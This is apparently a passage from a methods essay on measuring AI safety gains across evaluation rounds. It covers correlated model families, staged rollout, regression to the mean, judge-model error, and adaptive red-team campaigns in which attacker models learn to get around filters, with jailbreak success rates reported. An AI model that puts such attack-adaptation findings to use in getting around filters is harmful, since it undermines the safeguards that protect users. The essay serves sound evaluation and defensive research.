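Lu and Su don't require scores to be independent between models, because the round effect absorbs the average impact of a common shock fₜ. Only the part due to each model's extra sensitivity remains as noise. For a given shock, the covariance between these remainders for models i and j, with sensitivities λᵢ and λⱼ, is

fₜ² × Cov(λᵢ, λⱼ)

This is zero if the sensitivities of different models are independent. Lu and Su assume that they are, and that the true gains are too. Their theorem can therefore apply when there is a common shock, but not when a family of models is unusually sensitive to it.

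The staged example with 100 models shows the difference independence makes. An error of 10 points in the round 2 score of one group A model moved the estimated average gain by 0.20 points, so an error of 4 points moves it by 0.08. Suppose a new attack in round 2 changes the scores of 20 group A models by 4 points more or less than average. If the direction is independent for each model, most of the errors cancel, and the combined effect is typically about √20 × 0.08 = 0.36 points. If the 20 models belong to one family and all lose an extra 4 points, the estimated average gain falls by 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 points, which is more than the correct standard error of 1.13 points without the attack.

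In the with-and-without design, the extra sensitivity cancels if it lowers both of a model's scores by the same amount. Correlated true gains remain a problem in both designs. The evaluator can repeat the whole fit, leaving out one family at a time, but Lu and Su prove their result only for leaving out single, independent units. Extending their large-sample argument to families would require many independent families, not just many models.

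## Whether the rounds are comparable and planned in advance

Related models make the jackknife interval too narrow, but on average it is still centred on the right value. Other failures move the centre by shifting the models' estimated gains in the same direction. As with shared prompts, leaving out models doesn't reveal such a shift, and testing more models only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

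### When every model gets the measure at once

The simplest before-and-after study tests all the models in round 1, adds the safety measure to all of them, and tests them again in round 2. In the notation used earlier for Lu and Su's model, without the uneven shocks, model i has the scores

yᵢ₁ = aᵢ + r₁ + uᵢ₁

yᵢ₂ = aᵢ + gᵢ + r₂ + uᵢ₂

and its estimated gain is the second minus the first:

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + (r₂ − r₁) + (uᵢ₂ − uᵢ₁)

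The noise averages out over many models, but r₂ − r₁ is the same for all of them. Suppose the eight gains in the running example, which average 6 points, came from a study like this. If the attacks in round 2 were 6 points easier, the measure would have had no effect on average, but the t interval would still run from 1.2 to 10.8.

More rounds of the same kind don't help. If the measure is off for every model in rounds 1 to 3 and on in rounds 4 to 6, an analyst could add 3 points to every gain, subtract 3 from the last three round effects, and fit the scores exactly as well. The data can show only which models gained more than others. Lu and Su exclude this case by requiring each model's treatment to vary even after they subtract what is specific to the model and what all models share in a round. Here that leaves

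xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ − x̄ₜ + x̄ = 0

where x̄ₜ is the average treatment in round t and x̄ the average over all models and rounds.

One solution is to introduce the safety measure in stages. If the models that get a filter in round 2 rise by 5 points while those that get it later fall by 3, the filter's estimated gain is 8 points. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that models that never get the filter can serve as the comparison just as well as models that get it later.

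Health researchers call this a stepped wedge trial when they draw lots for the order in which hospitals or clinics start a new treatment. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) argue in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* for drawing lots because it rules out systematically biased allocation. When there are few units, they suggest matching similar ones first. An evaluator with eight models could form four pairs of similar models and toss a coin for each pair to decide which model gets the filter first.

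Staging can overstate the filter's current gain when attackers adapt. Suppose that in the staged design described earlier, where group A gets the filter in round 2 and group B in round 3, the filter raises scores by 8 points in round 2. By round 3 attackers have found ways around it, and it raises any model's score by only 5. Group A's scores fall by 3, which the joint fit attributes to a harder round. It therefore adds 3 points to group B's 5-point gain and estimates a gain of 8 for both groups.

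An untreated run in every round avoids this problem. The with-and-without design would show a gain of 8 points in round 2 and 5 in round 3, because both scores in a cell come from the same attacks. Medical trials that add treatments over time must similarly choose whether to compare a treatment only with control patients recruited alongside it or also with those recruited before it was available. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* warns that including the earlier patients without adjustment can bias the comparison if outcomes change over time. An evaluator who reuses last quarter's unprotected scores to save money takes the same risk.

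### When earlier results decide who gets the measure

Staging fails if the order of patching depends on the scores. Suppose 200 models all have a usual score of 60, with normal noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer applies a patch that has no effect to every model that scores below 60 in round 1, about half of them, and uses round 1 as the baseline.

The patched models were mostly unlucky in round 1. Their average error was −4 × √(2/π), or −3.2 points, so they scored 56.8 on average. In round 2 their average returned to 60, so the useless patch appears to have added 3.2 points. This is regression to the mean. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, it is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

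Leaving out models doesn't reveal the error, because every patched model has the same expected false gain. With 100 patched models, the jackknife standard error would be about 0.47 points and the interval would typically run from 2.3 to 4.1.

Comparing the patched models with the unpatched ones increases the bias. The unpatched models averaged 63.2 in round 1 by luck and then fall back to 60, so the difference between the two groups' changes is 6.4 points. *Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2025) gives the general formula for two periods, in which the bias is the average first-period error of the untreated units minus that of the treated units.

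The bias is smaller if models differ in safety, because a low score is then less likely to be due to bad luck. If the models' usual scores had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6 points, the false gain would be about 1.8 points before any comparison with unpatched models.

Strict exogeneity fails here. It requires the treatment in each round to be unrelated to the errors in all rounds, but the patch in round 2 depends on the error in round 1. Bonhomme contrasts it with sequential exogeneity, a weaker condition that allows the treatment to respond to past errors but not to current or future ones. He argues that economists assume the stronger condition far too readily. In studies of job training, for example, participants' earnings often dip just before they enrol, which suggests that enrolment responds to past earnings. The bias from a failure of strict exogeneity shrinks roughly in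 proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, so it is most serious with few rounds.

Deciding for a whole company at once doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Even if one model's bad luck doesn't influence the decision, a new attack that temporarily lowers the scores of all the company's models may well.

Running two baseline rounds and checking that the patched and unpatched models moved in parallel can also miss feedback. The check detects only whether selection depends on the change between the two rounds, but the bias depends on the level of the scores. If the developer patches the models whose two baseline scores have a below-average sum, the patched models are 2.3 points too low in both rounds. Their scores show no dip, but the patch still has a false gain of 2.3 points, or 4.5 compared with the unpatched models. Bonhomme makes the same point with a similar example.

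Statistical corrections help little in such short studies. The usual methods rely on earlier changes in treatment, but in round 1 no model has the patch yet. Bonhomme also cites Gary Chamberlain's proof that two periods of data cannot determine the average gain when gains differ between units and the on/off treatment may respond to past results.

Prevention is much easier. A schedule fixed before the first round creates no feedback, even if the measure reaches different models at different times (*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences*, 2026). A developer who wants to patch the weakest models first can still choose them, run a fresh baseline, and then patch them. If the noise is independent between rounds, the new baseline averages 60 in the example and the false gain disappears.

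### Red teams and developers that learn

Red teaming, in which people or programs search for ways to make a model misbehave, rarely follows a fixed plan. Developers train the model on the attacks that succeeded in one round before starting the next, so the treatment depends on earlier errors, as in the patching example.

A red team that learns can break strict exogeneity in the other direction. If a model has the filter in round 2, the team learns how to get around it, and the model scores lower in round 3 than it otherwise would. The error in round 3 then depends on the treatment in round 2, even if the evaluator fixed the schedule in advance.

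*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows how strong this learning can be. An attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a judge model marked which succeeded, and the attacker trained on the results. Each of three runs repeated this cycle 24 times. In two of the runs, the defending model also trained on successful attacks.

Later attacks resembled earlier successes. Early in one run, 13.4% of new attacks were closest to a previous success, compared with the 9.3% expected if every previous attack, successful or not, were equally likely to be the closest. Attacks close to a previous success also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. By the end, the variety of attacks on the same request had fallen by 30% to 48%.

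For a before-and-after study, the change in difficulty matters most. Tava also tested each stage of the attacker against the original, untrained defender. The share of successful attacks rose from 4% to between 53% and 84%. An evaluator who compared the first and last rounds would have concluded that the defender had become far less safe, although it never changed. Tava ran each condition only once and much of its analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures could differ in another run, but an increase this large is unlikely to be noise.

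### What an attack success rate measures

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the schedule is fixed and the attackers are equally skilled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for comparability. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, meaning the reported rates measure those quantities.

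Rounds commonly fail the first condition when the number of attempts changes. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success.

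The size of a safety gain also depends on the number of attempts. A filter that halves the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds by half a percentage point with one attempt and by 12 points with 392. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects, and a study that changes the number of attempts between rounds doesn't measure either effect.

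Validity depends on the requests and on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in one test set and found that answering them would clearly violate the relevant company policy in only one case. The judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes of its own. Write α for the true attack success rate, h for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f for the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

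hα + f(1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that h is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

Pairing doesn't solve this. If h and f are the same with and without the safety measure, the measured gain is the true gain times h − f, so at 0.76 and 0.16 a gain of 10 points would appear as 6. If the safety measure changes the style of the answers, h and f can change too. Going from the second pair of values to the first would produce a false gain of 14 points. If the new style affected all models in this way, leaving out models would not reveal the false gain.

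Chouldechova and colleagues therefore conclude that standardising the test setup isn't enough. They ask evaluators to define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, which for the first system is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5.

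### Changing the judge between rounds

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. The same judge model then scored these responses under 12 differently worded prompts that all used the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, the share of responses judged harmful varied by 24.2 points for DeepSeek V3 (from 13.3% to 37.5%), but by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. The average range across the six models was 13.4 points.

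Most of this variation came from surface wording rather than deliberate differences in how the prompts structured the task. The models' rankings were fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the results don't show which prompt is right.

If an evaluator scored round 1 with the prompt that gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate and round 2 with the prompt that gave it its lowest, Zhang's figures for the six models would show gains of 24.2, 14.7, 2.0, 13.6, 0 and 17.0 points, even though no response had changed. The average false gain is 11.9 points, and the leave-one-model-out t interval runs from 2.2 to 21.6. This is an extreme pair of prompts, but the evaluator could not detect the problem from the interval. Staged introduction wouldn't fully solve it, because the change of prompt affects some models much more than others and so isn't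 a common round effect.

Replacing the judge model can be just as disruptive. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), upgrading Mistral-Small to the next version replaced 59% of the proposals in the judge's top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

An evaluator can detect such changes with a fixed set of human-labelled responses, as *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes. The responses and labels never change, so any change in the scores must come from the judge. However, *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the cases it scores change, which is likely in a campaign with new attacks in each round. Detecting this requires new human labels in each round, not just the fixed set.

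### Robustness between model versions

A model can also change between rounds because its developer releases a new version. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests with two families of automated attack. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

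| Model | Confirmed attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then appeared to fall below the Opus 4.8 level. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the overall attack success rate tripled, but one attack family's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. An average gain across versions would hide these opposite changes.

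Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer attacker model, and didn't rerun Fable 5 against the new attacker. Some of the 5.5-point increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore come from the difference between rounds rather than between versions. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised success rates more evenly and not made the model safer in some areas. This supports a real change in the pattern of weaknesses, but the size of the overall change remains uncertain, as Franco acknowledges. Testing Fable 5 against the new attacker would resolve that uncertainty.

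### A fixed benchmark and an adaptive campaign

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which use standard conditions so that evaluators can repeat them across models and over time, from red teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial. The table applies this distinction to the assumptions behind the interval.

| Assumption | Fixed benchmark, rerun unchanged | Adaptive red-team campaign |
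|---|---|---|
| Rounds are equally hard | Holds apart from run-to-run noise | Usually fails as attackers improve |
| The treatment doesn't depend on earlier errors | Holds if the schedule is fixed | Fails if developers patch what the last round found |
| Errors don't depend on earlier treatments | Holds unless developers train on the test | Fails if attackers learn to get around the measure |
| Errors are independent between models | Doubtful, because all models answer the same prompts | Doubtful, especially if one team carries successful attacks from model to model |
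| The judge makes the same errors throughout | Plausible with a frozen judge and similar answers | Doubtful, because new attacks produce new kinds of answers |

On these assumptions, the fixed benchmark is clearly better. Defenders of adaptive testing reply that the fixed benchmark precisely measures the wrong thing, because real attackers adapt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that fixed benchmarks can lag behind new models and attack styles.

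Franco's results support this reply. Static attacks, which don't respond to the model's answers, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively. A safety measure that stopped every adaptive attack still couldn't gain more than 0.2 percentage points on a benchmark of these static attacks. The interval for that gain would be narrow and valid but of little use to anyone worried about determined attackers.

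### Keeping the attacks adaptive and the comparison valid

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of cases and a fresh one. The persistent set shows whether the model has changed on known attacks, and the fresh set shows whether the protection extends to new ones. The gain on the fresh set is valid only if the evaluator also runs the unprotected version on it.

The measured safety gain can depend on which version of the model the attackers practise on. Suppose attacks developed against the unprotected version succeed 40% of the time without a filter and 10% with it. The apparent gain is 30 points, but nobody has yet tried to defeat the filter. If a separate campaign against the protected version succeeds 30% of the time, the gain against attackers who adapt to the filter is only 10 points. Both figures can be useful, since the 30-point gain still describes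 attackers who don't know about the filter.

The evaluator can measure the second by running two campaigns on each model in every round, one with the safety measure and one without. Both should start with the same attacker and have the same budget, and neither should see the other's results. The attackers may learn freely within a campaign, but the evaluator resets them before the next round. If they kept what they had learned, a model's earlier treatment could again affect its later scores. The same judge should score both campaigns without knowing which is which, and people should check a sample of its verdicts from each.

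This design costs more, and its results are noisier because campaigns develop differently by chance. Two of Tava's runs had identical settings for the first two training steps, but after those steps the variety of attacks had fallen by 8.5% in one and risen by 7.4% in the other. If every model has its own pair of campaigns, this chance variation is independent between models, and the jackknife standard error includes it. If the evaluator saves money by running one pair of campaigns and reusing the attacks on all the models, chance variation in those campaigns shifts every model's gain together, and the standard error misses it because leaving out a model does not remove the shift from the others.
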